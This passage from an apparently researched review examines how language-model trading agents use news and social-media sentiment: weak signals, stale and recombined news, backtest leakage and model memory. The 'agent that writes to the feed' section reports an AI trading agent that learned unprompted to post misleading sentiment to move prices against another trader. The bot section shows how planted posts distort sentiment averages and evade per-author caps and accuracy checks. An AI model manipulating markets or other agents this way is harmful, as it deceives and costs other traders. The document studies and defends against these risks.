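where the Reddit score is upvotes minus downvotes, with negative totals set to zero. The index did no better at predicting direction, at 0.51 to 0.53. For AMC, however, it explained 8% of the variation in next-day returns, with the opposite sign from the one an enthusiastic reader would expect. The index was high on days when the price rose, and the price tended to fall the next day. A few extreme days could account for much of this result, because the significance test did not allow for AMC's changing volatility.

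Two features of the test should have raised the models' scores. Kilian and Kleffmann counted posts from the whole calendar day, including those written after the market closed, when some users could already see the after-hours price. Gemini's training text also almost certainly includes accounts of the GameStop episode. The study is still too small to rule out a signal as weak as the one in news, since a correlation of 0.02 would produce an AUC of only about 0.51.

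Kilian and Kleffmann spot-checked Gemini's labels but did not score them against human ones, so their study alone cannot show that the model read the posts correctly. D'Amico and colleagues' fine-tuned Mistral-7B labelled between 82% and 88% of posts correctly for each of the same three stocks, so a model can learn to read such posts well. However, there is no sign that labelling them more accurately helps predict the next day's direction.

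Kmak and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They trained a financial language model on 10,525 Reddit examples that ChatGPT had labelled or written, so that it could handle slang and emojis. Its sentiment scores had a correlation of 0.05 with GameStop's share price, compared with 0.52 for the number of comments. Both figures compare levels rather than changes, during a single bubble. The larger one suggests only that people commented more when the price was high, which isn't enough to support a trading rule.

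### What sentiment and attention predict

The number of posts and their tone carry different information. In *Market Signals from Social Media*, Cookson, Lu and colleagues (2025) built separate daily indexes of attention (how much people post) and sentiment (how optimistic they are) for the whole US market. They used posts from 2013 to 2021 on Twitter (now X), Stocktwits and Seeking Alpha, and removed the effects of company news and each company's usual level of attention and sentiment.

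High readings on the sentiment and attention indexes both predicted lower market returns over the next 20 trading days. High sentiment typically came after five days of rising prices, and the rise then reversed. High attention came after falling prices, which continued to fall. An agent that buys because sentiment is high would therefore tend to buy before prices fall.

Cookson and colleagues also tested a strategy that used each day's values of the two indexes to decide how much money to hold in the stock market the next day. It earned an average excess return of 4.6% a year, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.2. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio over nine years is about 0.33, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. The strategy worked almost as well when it could neither borrow nor sell short. This is the best evidence that social posts contain usable information, but the strategy used them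 to time the market, whereas most LLM trading agents use them to choose stocks.

For single stocks, the same researchers found earlier that high sentiment predicted slightly higher returns the next day, while high attention predicted lower ones. Such relations can also disappear. *Place Your Bets* (2024) examined "due diligence" posts on WallStreetBets, in which users present research and recommend a trade. Before the GameStop episode, the recommendations predicted both returns and news about companies' cash flows, but afterwards they predicted neither. Posts promoting stocks that were attracting attention, or that a wave of buying might push up, became much more common, and it was mainly these posts that became less informative. A model could still recognize a recommendation to buy after the episode, but the recommendation was no longer worth following.

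How informative a message is also depends on its author's investment strategy. *Wisdom or Whims* (2025) used language models to identify the strategies behind 96 million Stocktwits messages from nearly 840,000 users. It found that informativeness varied substantially by strategy and that users changed strategies as conditions changed. A platform-wide average mixes messages from all of these strategies.

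### Posts written with AI

Since late 2022, a growing share of posts has come from language models. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, ran GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, on articles and posts from June 2022 to December 2024. In a test on financial posts of known origin, GPTZero was right 98% of the time. On Seeking Alpha, the average probability that AI had written an article rose from almost zero to 13.7% in late 2023, then fell after the site began to discourage AI-written articles. On WallStreetBets, the average probability for posts reached 7.1% by the end of 2024.

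AI-written content showed almost opposite patterns on the two platforms. Seeking Alpha pays its authors, requires them to disclose their holdings and has editors review every article. Highly bullish AI-written articles on the site preceded returns 0.35% higher over the following week, with no later reversal, while the sentiment of other articles did not predict returns. On WallStreetBets, which has no review before publication, posts were 44% to 55% more likely to be AI-written after heavy buying by ordinary investors. Trading volume and volatility were higher after AI posts, and the odds of an extreme one-day gain rose by 44% over the next week. The tone of AI posts also strongly predicted the tone of the comments that followed.

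Hirshleifer and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to editorial review, but the platforms' users also differ. On both platforms, AI use may also reflect existing conditions rather than cause the outcomes. WallStreetBets users turned to AI when speculation was already under way. Seeking Alpha contributors used it more for companies with little news or analyst coverage, whose prices may adjust slowly whether a person or AI writes about them. The same sentiment score can therefore mean different things to a trading agent depending on the platform.

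### How bots bias the average

A person who writes with AI may still be expressing an opinion, but a bot can post without any investor behind it. Suppose that 1,000 people each write one post about a stock and 550 of the posts, or 55%, are positive. Somebody then adds 100 positive posts by bot. The positive share becomes

(550 + 100) / (1,000 + 100) = 59.1%.

Chance alone moves the positive share of 1,000 independent posts by about 1.6 percentage points, so a jump of 4.1 points would look like a real change of mood. The same jump would raise the average score from 0.10 to 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1.

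An agent could limit each author to one post. How much this helps depends on how many accounts the bot controls:

| Accounts behind the 100 bot posts | Positive share without a cap | Positive share with one post per author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.1% | 551 / 1,001 = 55.0% |
| 10 | 59.1% | 560 / 1,010 = 55.4% |
| 100 | 59.1% | 650 / 1,100 = 59.1% |

The per-account cap limits the influence of a single account that posts constantly, but not that of 100 separate accounts. It also can't stop a false post from a hijacked account that traders trust, and source weights, which count some authors more than others, would make such a post even more influential. Looser filters can miss even a single heavy poster. Cookson and colleagues, for example, removed users who posted more than 1,000 times in a day, so an account with 100 posts would have passed.

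*When bots mislead markets* (Tetik, 2026) simulated this kind of contamination with 1,091 financial tweets. The bots either reworded human tweets without changing the sentiment, posted only positive tweets, posted only negative ones, or produced tweets with some sentiment errors. Negative bots caused what Tetik calls critical distortion at 20% of the stream, and positive bots did so at 40%. Tetik links the difference to negativity bias, the tendency of investors and sentiment models to give bad news more weight.

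Simple arithmetic could produce the same gap. In Tetik's published code, *LLM Bot Contamination Risk in Social Media Sentiment Analysis*, bots replace human tweets, and one warning threshold is a shift of more than ten points in the positive share. If p is the original positive share and c is the share of bots, positive bots raise the positive share by c(1 − p) and negative bots lower it by cp, so negative bots have a larger effect when most posts are positive. With p at 70%, negative bots shift the positive share by 14 points when they make up 20% of the stream, while positive bots shift it by 9 points at 30% and 12 points at 40%. Because the code raises the bot share in steps of ten points, the shift first passes the threshold at 20% for negative bots and 40% for positive bots. The code calculates this shift from the tweets' assigned labels, so no reader's bias affects it.

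Tetik also found that the F1 score stayed stable while the error in measured sentiment grew. This finding applies more widely because a classifier can label every bot post correctly, as positive or negative, and still misrepresent what investors think. A developer who monitors only labelling accuracy would therefore miss the attack. The simulation used a word-based statistical classifier and VADER, so it does not measure how far a language model's scores would move, but even a more accurate model could not recover the opinions that bots have displaced.

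Bots seem to affect real prices too. *Machine Tweeting*, a study of companies' earnings announcements on Twitter, found that when bots spread these announcements, share prices rose briefly and then fell back. This is probably because the bots amplified investors' overreaction.

### An agent that writes to the feed

Other researchers have shown planted posts to teams of agents, but a trading agent can also learn to write misleading posts by itself. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) simulated a market by replaying real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one index fund over five days. One trader bought or sold about once a minute based on the sentiment of recent posts on a social feed. The other learned by trial and error, and its only reward was the change in its portfolio's value.

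At each step, the learning trader chose how many shares to buy or sell and picked a number from −1 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive). In one version of the experiment, a small Llama model turned that number into a post with the matching tone, and the post went into the feed that the other trader read. Byrd did not tell the learning trader what the number did or instruct it to mislead anyone.

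The learning trader's average profit rose by 50%, from about $533 to $803 a day, when it could post. The trader that followed the feed lost 14% more. Byrd concludes that the learning trader had discovered how to use its posts to move prices in its favour, much as human promoters do when they talk up a share before selling it.

The size of the effect is uncertain because profits varied by thousands of dollars between trials. If the 180 trials in each version were independent, the chance error in the $270 gain would be about $200, though it may be smaller because both versions replayed the same days. Byrd also measured profits on the same data that the trader had learned from, which makes any learned strategy look more reliable than it would be on a new day.

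The feed-follower lost only about $2.50 more a day, which cannot have paid for most of the learning trader's gain. Its trades could have moved the price, letting the learning trader profit from the replayed historical orders, which could not change in response. Real traders would adjust, and a better-designed agent might learn to ignore a feed that kept misleading it.

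## How fast does news lose its value?

For large US companies, most of the price move associated with a news item happens before an agent can trade on it. An agent can also end up using old information in three ways. An outlet may publish an item after the price has moved. A website may repeat or combine old stories so that they look new. And the model may interpret a new item using knowledge that stops at its training cutoff.

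### Items that follow the price

If an article appears after a share price has fallen, a model that labels it negative will match the price move whether or not it has understood the event. In *Track or Follow?*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a trading system to distinguish the two cases.

Each week, the system chose a portfolio from the 100 most heavily traded companies in the S&P 500. It read headlines and summaries from Benzinga, a commercial newswire. For each item, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, answered a fixed set of multiple-choice questions, with a code in place of the company's name. One question asked how the development would affect the company's business, with five answers from "clearly harmful" to "clearly helpful". The item's score was the average of the answers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Ordinary code then chose the trades and limited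 how much any text could change a position.

Feng and colleagues fixed the questions, the model version and the main analysis before they unlocked the return data, and recorded a digital fingerprint of the plan so that any later change could be detected. For each of 115 weekly decisions from July 2024 to September 2026, they compared the ranking of items by score with the ranking by abnormal return over the day of the event and the next trading day. Across 27,556 items, the rank correlation averaged 0.119, about six times the 0.02 that careful tests find between sentiment scores and later returns.

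But that two-day return includes price moves from before publication. Suppose a contributor publishes "Larkfield shares slide after van recall" at 14:00, when the price has already dropped from $40.00 to $38.65. A model that answers "harmful" agrees with the day's fall of $1.40, but only five cents of that fall happens after publication.

Feng and colleagues therefore measured the return again, from the first trade after publication to the close of the next trading day. The correlation fell to 0.023. The correlation for FinBERT, an older model trained on financial text, also fell, from 0.094 to 0.004, so the problem isn't specific to GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini's remaining correlation of 0.023 is about the size of the signal other careful tests have found.

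Only some of these findings were part of the original plan:

| Finding | Result (95% interval) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores with returns around the event | 0.119 (0.098 to 0.140) | Pre-registered main test, supported |
| The same, after GPT-4.1 mini's release | 0.115 (0.090 to 0.140) | Pre-registered estimate |
| Change in the weekly ranking of stocks from adding the model's judgments | −0.016 (−0.029 to −0.002) | Pre-registered main test of a gain, not supported |
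| Correlation from the first trade after publication | 0.023 (0.005 to 0.041) | Exploratory |
| Earnings items that appeared after the company's filing | 72% | Exploratory |
| Items that reported the price move: contributors, newsdesk | 19.0%, 0.6% | Exploratory |

Exploratory results usually deserve less trust because researchers choose the analysis after seeing the data. This is a concern for the 0.023, whose interval starts just above zero, but less so for the timing of earnings items, which is a simple count.

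Feng and colleagues matched 2,709 earnings news items to the 8-K, the form on which a US company reports its results to the SEC. The SEC records when it accepts each form, which provides a timestamp independent of the news vendor's. Among the items that came after the filing, the median delay was 32 minutes.

Articles about the price move itself account for another part of the gap. Named contributors wrote 36% of the items and were far more likely than newsdesk staff to mention how the share had moved. Among items that a simple text search flagged as mentioning a move, the correlation around the event was 0.341. Among the remaining items it was 0.089, still well above the correlation measured from publication.

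An agent could try to gain time by reading the filing instead of the article. To estimate the most this could achieve, Feng and colleagues treated each judgment of an earnings item as if it had been available when the SEC accepted the filing. The correlation between the judgments and the remaining return was then 0.088, compared with −0.041 when measured from the article's publication. The estimate is generous because the judged articles came out after the filings and some mentioned the price move. It also assumes that the agent can trade outside regular hours. If the agent instead bought at the next regular opening, the correlation was −0.021.

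The system was slower than that, because it decided after the last close of the week and traded at the next opening. By then, the two-day window around the event had ended for 81% of the items. To test whether the model's judgments still helped, Feng and colleagues compared the full system with a version that used only numerical data computed by code. Adding the judgments did not improve the ranking of stocks by their return over the following week, and may have made it slightly worse.

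The code that combined the judgments was partly responsible. In a trial before the main test, it recovered only 37% of an artificial signal that Feng and colleagues had added to the data, so it could have lost a weak real signal too. However, in an exploratory check that bypassed this code, the item scores had almost no correlation (−0.004) with the following week's returns.

### How early does the price move?

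Benzinga is one feed, and its readers trade mostly large companies. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues, 2026) studied a much wider collection of 4.57 million articles on about 3,000 US stocks from 2023 to 2026. A language model labelled a sample by event type, and a smaller model trained on those labels classified most of the rest. The study then measured each stock's abnormal return from five trading days before each article was published to 20 days after.

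By the close of publication day, prices had moved 0.58% in the direction of the news on average. Twenty trading days later, the total move was 0.20%. Some of this drop was unrelated to the news, because most stocks in the sample fell slightly behind the market benchmark whether or not they were in the news, and 73% of the news was positive. Kargarzadeh and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average drift of similar-sized stocks with neutral news. For days 6 to 20, the corrected drift was within 0.02 percentage points of zero after both good and bad news.

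Earnings news shows most clearly that prices move before publication. Prices moved 1.41% in the direction of the news over the six trading days ending on publication day, and only 0.42 percentage points of that came on the day itself. Some of the earlier move shows up only because the data include follow-up articles, which describe changes that have already happened. With first reports only, the six-day move was 1.02%.

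The average also hides differences between kinds of news. After the correction, these drifts remained over days 6 to 20:

| Kind of news | Further move in the direction of the news |
|---|---|
| Dividends and share buybacks | +0.35% |
| Earnings results | +0.22% |
| Changes of leadership | −0.18% |
| Product launches | −0.18% |
| Economic news applied to one stock | −0.34% |

Prices kept moving the same way after news with hard figures and partly reversed after softer stories. The results for leadership and product launches are borderline after accounting for the number of categories tested. All five drifts are small compared with trading costs.

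The type of source also affected how late an item was. For articles on portals, aggregators, mainstream news sites and retail-analysis sites, the price had typically moved 0.8% to 1.1% in the direction of the news between five days before publication and the end of publication day. For press-release wires, it had moved −0.06%, because the release itself is usually the event. Wires are therefore fresher, but the company writes the text, and the price tended to move back slightly over the following weeks.

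Waiting for a rumour to be confirmed is a sensible precaution against false news, but a study by Kargarzadeh and colleagues suggests that an agent that waits will miss nearly all of the price move. The study paired 17,510 rumours with the next non-rumour report of the same type about the same company, typically two trading days later. Prices moved 0.36% in the rumour's direction on the day of the rumour and 0.01% on the day of the later report, though some pairs may link unrelated events.

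### Can an agent trade overnight news at the open?

Companies publish much of their news while the regular market is closed, which seems to give slow readers time to catch up. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trader who buys at the opening price can still profit from that news. At 09:15 New York time, 15 minutes before the open, several models read the news on S&P 500 companies since the previous close, with names, dates and price moves removed. They predicted how each share would perform relative to the market and its sector. The final test covered 13,748 company-days from January to July 2026, whose returns stayed locked until the analysis plan was complete.

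The predictions of three commercial models had a rank correlation of 0.074 to 0.077 with the price move from the previous close to the open, but only −0.001 to 0.002 with the move from the open to the close. The models could interpret the news, but the opening price already reflected that information.

This result has two limitations. Dehkordi and colleagues pre-registered hypotheses about Laya-Fin, a model they had trained themselves, but its correlations were too small to support them (0.015 before the open and 0.010 after). The commercial models were included for comparison and had failed an advance check because they could often identify the company in the masked news. Recognition probably doesn't explain the pattern, however, because the untrained version of Laya, which rarely recognized companies, also matched the overnight move and not the later one.

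The overnight figure also overstates what the models could forecast, because US shares trade from 04:00 and part of the move had already happened by 09:15. For one of the commercial models, the correlation was 0.115 when a company's latest article had arrived after 08:00, 0.061 when it had arrived between 04:00 and 08:00, and 0.024 when it had arrived before 04:00. An agent that can trade before the open might capture some of the move after a late article, but the study did not measure how much.

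A small drift after the open remains possible. The 95% interval for Laya-Fin runs from −0.014 to 0.037, which includes the 0.02 found elsewhere. The drift Lopez-Lira and Tang found was strongest in small companies, which the S&P 500 excludes. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* has five authors, all of whom are also on Dehkordi's team, and both studies use a news feed from a company that employs some of them. Feng and colleagues' similar result is valuable support because it comes from a different team and a different feed.

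### Old stories that look new

Follow-up coverage of stories already running made up 55% of the articles in Kargarzadeh and colleagues' collection. Merger stories ran for 12.9 trading days on average, earnings stories for 2.3 and product launches for 0.9. An agent that treats every article as new evidence will count the same event many times.

Investors traded on stale news long before language models. Tetlock (2011), in *All the News That's Fit to Reprint*, measured how stale a story was by how closely its text resembled the previous ten stories about the same company. Share prices responded less to stale stories, but the move on the day of a stale story tended to reverse over the following week, which means some investors had reacted to information already in the price. Individual investors traded more aggressively on news when it was stale, and the reversals were larger in stocks where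 they were more active. An agent that buys on repeated good news risks buying just before the price falls back.

Fedyk and Hodson (2019), in *When Can the Market Identify Old News?*, found that old news is harder to recognize when an article combines facts from several earlier articles (a recombination) than when it copies one (a reprint). No single earlier article contains all the facts in a recombination. In October 2012, for example, one outlet reported that the drug company Celgene would collaborate with VentiRx, and another reported that Celgene had an option to buy VentiRx. A third article repeated both facts and added nothing new.

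Fedyk and Hodson showed 41 finance professionals a stream of headlines about an invented company and asked them to rate how new each one was on a seven-point scale. New headlines scored 4.52 on average, recombinations of earlier headlines 3.03 and reprints 2.61. In both recombinations and reprints, 81.1% of the words came from earlier headlines, so the difference between their scores came from how the old facts were arranged.

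Share prices showed the same pattern. Fedyk and Hodson analysed 17 million articles that passed through Bloomberg terminals from 2000 to 2014. They classed an article as old if at least 60% of its distinct words had appeared in the five most similar earlier articles about the company. When 10% of a company's articles were recombinations instead of reprints, its share price moved 13 basis points further the next trading day, up or down, and was more likely to reverse over the following week. The published version, *When can the market identify old news?* (Fedyk and Hodson, 2023), reports that investors reacted less to old news over the years, but their extra reaction to recombinations grew.

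This matters for agent design because many agents produce recombinations themselves. For instance, the merged daily summaries in Agent Market Arena avoid repetition within the day, but they can also mix Monday's facts into Tuesday's news and drop the dates that would separate them. Fedyk and Hodson tested people, so a language model might be better or worse at noticing old news.

### The United Airlines story of 2008

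An old story can also be false when it is read as current news. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reconstructs the best-known case. In December 2002, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that United Airlines' parent company was filing for bankruptcy. On Sunday, 7 September 2008, the article appeared among the most-viewed business stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper, apparently without a date. Google News then indexed the page.

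The next morning, an employee of a financial information company searched for recent bankruptcies and found it:

- **10:53:** The employee sent a summary to Bloomberg's service for professional investors. United's shares were trading at $11.85.
- **10:57:** The price began to fall sharply.
- **11:00:** It reached $3.00.
- **11:03:** A headline citing the article appeared on Bloomberg's news terminals.
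- **11:07:** The Nasdaq exchange halted trading, with the price already back at about $8.
- **11:16:** Bloomberg published United's denial.
- **12:30:** Trading resumed near $11.25.

The shares closed at $10.92, down 11.2% on the day. Although anyone could by then know that the story was six years old, the shares took about a week to return to the level that Carvalho and colleagues predicted from the market, other airlines and the oil price. Shares in four other US airlines fell 26% to 32% at their lowest and closed down 2.5% to 5.3%.

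The companies involved disagreed about whether a careful reader could have noticed that the story was old. Schaper, reporting for NPR, said the research firm insisted that the story on Google was dated 8 September 2008, while a *Tribune* spokesman said its content was clearly about 2002. An agent that relied on the displayed date would have made the same mistake. But the article also gave United's share price as 97 cents, when the shares were trading at around $12. An agent with both the text and current prices in its prompt could catch that contradiction if it compared them before trading.

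### When the model is out of date

A language model could also recognize the United article because it had learned about the 2002 bankruptcy in training. But its training text ends at a date called the training cutoff, and the model may misread news that depends on later events. Suppose Larkfield suspended its dividend last year and now announces a payment. A model with a cutoff before the suspension may treat the payment as routine, while investors see it as a recovery.

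Feng and colleagues' results show little sign that such gaps hurt. GPT-4.1 mini's knowledge stops in June 2024, but the correlation around the event was still 0.115 in the 73 weeks after the model's release in April 2025. The overall average of 0.119 implies about 0.126 for the 42 earlier weeks, which is only slightly higher. However, the model saw codes instead of company names, so it could use little of what it knew about a company, current or outdated. The test therefore shows that a model's general ability to read business news lasts for at least two years, but not that an agent which sees "Larkfield" and relies on its memory of the company will do as well.

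Outdated knowledge could also have contributed to the decline in Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy. They used the same GPT-4 model throughout, so its knowledge was one month old at the start of their test and 32 months old at the end. Their data cannot easily separate this explanation from their own, which is that more investors were using language models.

### Does it help to tell an agent how old an item is?

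Developers limit the age of news in different ways. Chen and Wang gave their models only articles published between the previous market close and 09:00, and included each article's age in hours. *CLQT* (2026), a test for agents that manage portfolios, uses news going back seven days or to one day before the agent last adjusted its portfolio, whichever is earlier. It also keeps daily sentiment averages and labels their trend as improving, deteriorating or stable.

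*When News Gets Old* (Song and Xiang, 2026) compared telling a model the age of each news item with removing old items before the model sees them. The study covered ten large US companies, including Apple, Boeing and Coca-Cola, and the only news it used was their annual and quarterly SEC reports. GPT-4.1 mini read an excerpt from each report and returned a signal of +1 (favourable), 0 (neutral) or −1 (unfavourable), which stayed in force until the company's next report.

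Each week from 2023 to 2025, a second step chose one of 56 fixed portfolios or kept the current holdings. GPT-4.1 mini made this choice in one version, and a program trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) made it in another. Both saw only the signals, recent returns and volatility, and the current holdings, not the reports themselves. Song and Xiang also delayed the reports by one or four weeks to imitate a slow feed. The version with ages received the number of weeks since each report was published and the number since it arrived. For example, a report delivered today after a four-week delay has values of 4 and 0.

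The filter follows a simple rule. If z is a report's signal and τ is its age since publication in weeks, then

filtered signal = z if τ ≤ 8, and 0 if τ > 8.

The language model earned these average annual returns after trading costs:

| Information given to the model | No delay | One-week delay | Four-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market data and holdings only | 18.02% | 18.02% | 18.02% |
| Plus all report signals | 17.60% | 16.19% | 16.02% |
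| Plus all report signals and their ages | 16.73% | 13.26% | 17.17% |
| Plus signals up to eight weeks old | 20.16% | 18.35% | 18.43% |

Filtering gave the highest return at every delay. Giving the model the reports' ages raised returns at four weeks but lowered them at zero and one week. The prompt defined the ages but gave no guidance on how quickly a report loses value, so the model had to estimate this itself.

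The table is weak evidence for filtering, though. Song and Xiang made 36 comparisons, testing each treatment against the unfiltered signals for every year, delay and type of decision-maker. In their main analysis, every 95% interval included zero. When they allowed for longer-lasting dependence between weeks, only one interval excluded it. At the four-week delay, filtering raised the language model's return by 4.3 points in 2023, lowered it by 3.9 in 2024 and raised it by 6.8 in 2025. Even the 2025 gain has an interval of −6.6 to 20.0 points.

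The filter may also have helped by removing most of the news. Companies report about every 13 weeks. With a four-week delay, a report is four weeks old when it arrives and the filter drops it four weeks later, so its signal is active for only about four weeks in 13. This is consistent with Song and Xiang's finding that the filter removed roughly 70% of the non-neutral signals. With the filter, the model returned 18.43%, only 0.4 points more than the 18.02% it earned with no reports. Holding all ten stocks in equal amounts earned 17.63%.

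Telling GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, the age of each report had mixed effects. With a four-week delay, it changed the model's annual return by +5.4, +0.5 and −4.4 percentage points in the three years. Making every report 12 weeks older changed the reinforcement-learning program's choice of portfolio in 52% of cases, but the program did not consistently put less weight on older signals. Its returns at the four-week delay were nearly the same with ages (18.02%) as without (17.81%).

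### Choosing a half-life

A hard cutoff treats a report as fully informative at eight weeks and worthless a day later. The usual alternative is exponential decay, in which an item loses half its weight over each fixed period, called the half-life. For an item of age τ and a half-life h, in the same units,

weight = 2^(−τ/h).

Song and Xiang's paper contains a simulation that gives realistic values for h. In it, each company is in a good or bad state that persists from week to week, and a report describes that state imperfectly. In a fast-changing market, the correlation between the state now and the state some weeks ago shrinks by a factor of 0.7 a week, a half-life of about two weeks. In a slow-changing market the factor is 0.94, a half-life of about 11 weeks. For an item with a sentiment score of −0.6, the three rules give:

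| Age of the item | Eight-week cutoff | Half-life of 2 weeks | Half-life of 11 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 2 weeks | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.53 |
| 4 weeks | −0.60 | −0.15 | −0.47 |
| 8 weeks | −0.60 | −0.04 | −0.36 |
| 12 weeks | 0 | −0.01 | −0.28 |

The cutoff gives a report its full score in the fast market long after its description of the company is out of date, and it discards a report in the slow market that is still nearly half as informative as when it was new.

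These half-lives describe how long a report stays true of a company, which is much longer than it stays profitable to trade on. A factory fire may hurt a company for a year, but the share price can adjust in minutes. A half-life of 30 minutes might be more appropriate for an agent trying to catch that adjustment, and an item read four hours late would then have a weight of 2^(−8), or 0.4%. The choice of h therefore depends on whether the agent is estimating the health of a business or the next price move.

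A single half-life also cannot suit every kind of news. Kargarzadeh and colleagues found that prices continued in the direction of earnings news for weeks but partly reversed after product launches. Decay can shrink a positive score towards zero but never make it negative, so it cannot represent a reversal. The right half-life may also change over time, so a value fitted to one period could be too long or too short in the next. *Time Variation in the News–Returns Relationship* (Glasserman, Li and Mamaysky, 2023) found that price responses to both new and older news grew stronger when financial intermediaries could bear more risk and when passive funds owned less of the market.

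## How can a test be limited to what was known at the time?

Developers usually choose a half-life, a prompt or a model by running a backtest, which replays past news and prices and records what the agent would have traded. A backtest is informative only if each simulated decision uses only information that existed when it would have been made. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes two ways later information can enter a backtest. In feature leakage, the data contain something that appeared after the decision. In parametric leakage, the model learned the outcome in training, so dating every news item correctly does not prevent it.

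### When the archive shows news too early

Suppose an archive stores the Larkfield recall with its date but no time. The backtest treats the item as available from the start of the day and trades at the opening price, $40.00 at 09:30. The simulated agent sells short and buys the shares back at the close for $38.60, a gain of 3.5%. But Larkfield published the release at 10:00. A real agent selling short at 10:05 would have received $38.80 a share and gained 0.5%.

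The missing time adds 3 percentage points to this trade. Such errors don't cancel out over many trades, because a model that interprets the news correctly will usually trade in the direction of the coming move. If one article in 20 has this error, the average gain per trade rises by 15 basis points, about five times the return that a fairly positive news score predicts.

Wang measured a similar fault with real headlines from 2026. The simple trading rule was to buy a stock for one day after a headline reported that the company had beaten estimates or raised its outlook, and to short it after a miss or a cut. When Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date and traded from one close to the next, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade. When headlines could be used only from their publication time and trades began at the next opening price, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. All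 of the apparent profit came from 178 headlines published after the market had closed. Trades on those headlines earned an average of 103.0 basis points under calendar dating and lost 8.3 under correct timing.

Dating headlines by calendar day also distorts comparisons between kinds of news, because some kinds come out after the close more often than others. About 39% of headlines with new earnings facts did, compared with only 1% of those about analysts' ratings. With calendar dates, 5 of 22 combinations of news type and direction appeared to predict the next day's return, but none did when publication times were used.

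LLM trading agents did not profit from the same leak. In 18 pairs of runs, Wang let agents that decided at the close see that evening's headlines. Their returns were 1.4 points lower on average than without them, with an interval from 4.4 points lower to 1.9 points higher. Their orders still filled at the next opening price, which already reflected the evening's news. The simple rule's large false profit required both seeing the headline early and trading at a price from before the news.

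Developers can also leak future information when they train a model on labelled news. If they choose the test articles at random, articles from the same week, or near-copies of one story, end up in both the training and test sets. *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (Xue, Guesmi and colleagues, 2026) compared random splits with chronological ones, in which every test article is later than every training article. The study used 49,799 articles and 16 combinations of model and input to predict whether a share would rise or fall. It scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. When rises and falls are equally common, a score of m corresponds to an accuracy of about (1 + m)/2.

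| Model and input | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest on full text and other data | 0.157 (58% accuracy) | 0.032 (52%) |
| Random forest on FinBERT's encoding of titles | 0.154 (58%) | 0.051 (53%) |
| Linear classifier on the same encoding | 0.068 (53%) | 0.060 (53%) |

Random splits inflated scores by up to 6.5 times, and did so most in flexible models with many inputs. Xue and colleagues caution that the ratio of the random-split score to the chronological score becomes meaningless when the chronological score is near zero. In another collection of articles, one model had a ratio of 28.9 because its chronological score was 0.001.

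Of the news types tested, only merger news kept a clear signal in a chronological test, with a score of 0.138, and that signal was absent from US news from 2009 to 2020. The score may also include price moves that no agent could have traded, because the return for news released after the close runs from that close to the next opening price and so includes the overnight reaction.

Search tools create a leak that is harder to see. Even if an agent in a backtest limits its web search to pages from before the decision date, those pages may contain later edits. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes and DuckDuckGo's on 389. It found pervasive leakage that substantially inflated measured forecasting skill.

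The ranking of search results can also leak later information, even when every page dates from the period. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a search for "wuhan" limited to articles from before the COVID-19 pandemic prominently shows the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only later. Both studies suggest searching stored copies of the web from the period. These copies preserve each page's original text, but the search program must also rank the pages without using later information.

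### When the model remembers what happened

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and on 29 July its shares traded up about 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020. They asked whether the share price had gone up or down, with "don't know" as a third option. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If a backtest shows this model the Kodak headline, its result can't be used to determine whether the model interpreted the news or recalled the outcome.

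Gao and colleagues turned this query into a general test. They define a model's lookahead propensity for a company and date as

propensity = P(up) + P(down),

which is the probability that the model commits to an answer instead of "unknown". For Llama-3.3-70B, the average was well above zero for the years in its training data and fell almost to zero after its cutoff in December 2023. They then fitted the regression

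next-day return = a + b(signal) + c(propensity) + d(signal × propensity) + error,

where the signal is the model's reading of a headline. If d is positive, the readings predict returns better on days the model seems to remember. In the training years, a one-step better reading predicted a return 0.21% higher, and a one-standard-deviation rise in propensity increased this effect by about a third.

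Memory probably explains the extra effect, but headlines may also really matter more on memorable days. The effect disappeared in 2024, after the cutoff, as it should if memory caused it. But the propensity was close to zero almost everywhere by then, so the test had little variation to use.

A model can also use its knowledge of a period without recalling any single outcome. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models monthly snapshots of the US economy and asked for hypotheses about which way markets would move. Jia compared how often the models were pessimistic in crisis months, such as late 2008, and in calm ones. Some versions of the task gave the snapshot a false date, five and a half years from the true one, and the models' pessimism often followed the false date despite the economic data. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap in pessimism between crisis and calm months was 49.5 points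 larger when Jia sorted the answers by false date than by true date. All six 2026 models reacted to dates, but none of the three 2024 models that Jia could measure did. Backtests of newer models therefore need more care.

### How much does memory inflate returns?

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the largest estimate. It tested five trading agents, including FinMem and TradingAgents, on GPT-4o, whose training cutoff was October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in the second and third quarters of 2021, which fell within the training period, and in the second half of 2024, which came after the cutoff. The market rose by similar amounts in both periods (13.79% and 13.35%), but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later period, and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower.

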